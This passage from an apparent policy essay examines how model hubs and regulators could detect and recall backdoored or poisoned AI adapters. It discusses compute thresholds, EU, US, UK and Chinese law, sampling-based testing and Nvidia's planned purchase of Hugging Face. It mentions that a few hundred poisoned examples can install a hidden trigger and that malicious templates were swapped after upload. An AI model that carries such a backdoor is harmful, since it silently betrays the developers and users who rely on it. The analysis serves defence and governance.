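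Adapters fall far below this. A common estimate for training is six operations for each weight and each token, so Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The imaginary coding adapter might have 20,000 training examples of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. By the same formula, training it takes at most 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. A merge needs no training. Computing power is a reasonable way to identify people who make substantially new models, as the threshold does, but it is a poor measure of the danger from hidden behaviors because a few hundred poisoned examples can install a backdoor.

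The Act puts more responsibility on companies that build products. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, call for measures against data poisoning and tampered pre-trained components. So a company that used the adapter in such a system would have to address the risk of backdoors, while the person who uploaded it would usually have no duties under the Act. Malware laws could still apply to a deliberate attacker, if anyone could identify that person.

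The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a general-purpose model as its provider, not the site that hosts it. Hosts come under the Digital Services Act. They must let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and don't act promptly. EU law bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. Hosts must also give uploaders reasons for a removal, and ConductAtlas notes that European users can take a dispute to a certified outside body. These rules work for an adapter that delivers malware but help less with one that gives slightly biased advice, which may be legal.

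In the United States, a copyright owner has a clearer way to get a model taken down than a security researcher does. ConductAtlas describes how a copyright notice can get a model disabled and how the uploader can contest it. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and has required them to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act covers images and videos, not the adapters that can produce them, but a similar duty to look for copies of malicious models would be useful.

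British and Chinese rules also only partly cover hubs, and neither country's rules create a system for recalling a bad adapter. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it a crime to supply an AI model adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. Because the bill targets a model's purpose, it could cover a small adapter that falls below every computing threshold. China's 2023 rules for public AI services require providers to use base models from lawful sources, and changes to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for more monitoring of AI risks.

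### Lessons from disease surveillance

Health authorities don't test everyone for every disease, and hubs can't examine every adapter in depth. Authorities use random samples to estimate how common a disease is. If a share p of adapters contain a backdoor and a test detects a share d of those, the chance that n randomly chosen adapters all appear clean is

(1 − pd)ⁿ

If one adapter in 1,000 is bad and the test catches 80% of bad adapters, a hub has to test about 3,750 adapters to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If one in 10,000 is bad, it has to test about 37,500. Random sampling would be a poor way to catch rare attackers, but testing even a few thousand adapters would provide the first real estimate of how common hidden behaviors are, including accidental ones, which may be more common than deliberate ones.

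Authorities also watch selected places, such as certain clinics or a city's wastewater, for early signs of problems. A hub's sentinel sites would be its most widely used uploads. Fewer than 3,000 models accounted for almost half of Hugging Face's downloads over five years. A hub could, for instance, test an adapter when it passed 1,000 downloads and again whenever its owner changed it. It could also test the models that the busiest repackaging accounts work from, since three of these accounts made more than half of the compressed uncensored models. A download threshold would not protect people who downloaded the adapter before it was tested, and it could miss an attack aimed at a small group, such as the developers at one company.

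Hugging Face could quarantine new accounts by keeping them off the trending list for a week. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached the top of that list within 18 hours. People could still download a new account's models from a direct link, but an attacker couldn't use inflated figures to attract strangers so soon. A patient attacker would wait out the week. The hub would also have to check every later change, because Mir2k changed one model's template four days after uploading it and the other's after two days. Honest newcomers, who greatly outnumber attackers, would lose some early attention.

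Backdoored adapters are harder to notice than disease outbreaks because sick people go to a doctor, while an adapter's users see nothing wrong until the trigger appears. Waiting for complaints therefore won't work well. Hubs do have the advantage of keeping exact copies of old uploads, so whenever researchers discover a new kind of backdoor, a hub can test everything it still stores.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

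Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, but the purchase has changed nothing yet. On 4 December, the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer, and that users could choose their own software, cloud services and chips. Nvidia's hardware "will not be required" to build on or deploy through the site. Huang also wrote that Nvidia's resources could help improve safety and model evaluation, but that statement does not commit the company to testing adapters for backdoors or setting up a recall system.

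Nvidia could easily afford both. Even running Lelle's behavioral test on 100,000 adapters would be little work for the largest maker of AI chips. The company also has a commercial reason to keep the hub trustworthy, since people who use open models need chips to run them.

If Nvidia buys Hugging Face, it would decide how strictly to screen its own models and those of its competitors. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of models to the site, with more than 500. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Stronger screening would make these questions more pressing, because a system that blocks malicious adapters could also hide competitors' models.

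### The case for keeping hubs open

Defenders of open hubs can point out that outsiders found most of the known attacks. Düzgün and the researchers at Pillar, JFrog and Pluto all worked outside Hugging Face and could inspect the files because the files were public. A model that a company offers only through an online service could have hidden behaviors too, but nobody outside the company can inspect its weights. Researchers also need thousands of public adapters to build better detectors.

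Restrictions would hurt small developers most. A student who makes an adapter for a minority language probably can't pay for identity checks, audits and legal advice as a large company can, and may give up or share the file somewhere with no scanning. Identity checks would also hurt people who have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym, especially in countries where their work could get them into trouble. The harm to all of these people would be immediate, while no one has yet found a malicious backdoor in the weights of a popular upload.

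Central control has its own dangers. The July intrusion showed that an attacker can get into the largest hub's systems. Civitai's ban followed pressure from payment processors, so companies with no AI expertise can influence which models people can get. If one hub became the only approved source, a mistake, a break-in or a commercial decision there would affect everyone. Hugging Face has argued that open access lets diverse groups judge a model's effects on society, though its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* accepts that a host bears some responsibility for harm it might amplify.

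These are strong arguments against requiring permission to publish, but weaker ones against testing what people have already published. Public files make outside inspection possible, but somebody still has to do it, and Düzgün's scan didn't examine the weights. Testing the few thousand most popular uploads in detail would use the hub's openness without reducing it. An adapter with 50 downloads would face no more scrutiny than it does now, and small developers would have no extra costs if the hub paid for the tests.

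Several organizations could also share the work, which would reduce the risk of relying on one gatekeeper. Universities and security companies could publish their own lists of bad files, and users could choose which lists their software checks. Signatures that users verify themselves would limit the damage from a break-in. An uploader who disagreed with a warning could respond publicly and appeal, while the file stayed available with the warning attached. Most people would probably accept removing malware, or a working backdoor that runs commands, before an appeal is heard.

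Openness makes a complete recall impossible because people are free to keep and share copies. A ban can also drive some models to other sites, as defenders of openness rightly say. People moved the Civitai models because they wanted what those models did. But most users of a backdoored coding adapter would replace it if a warning reached them, because they want working code.
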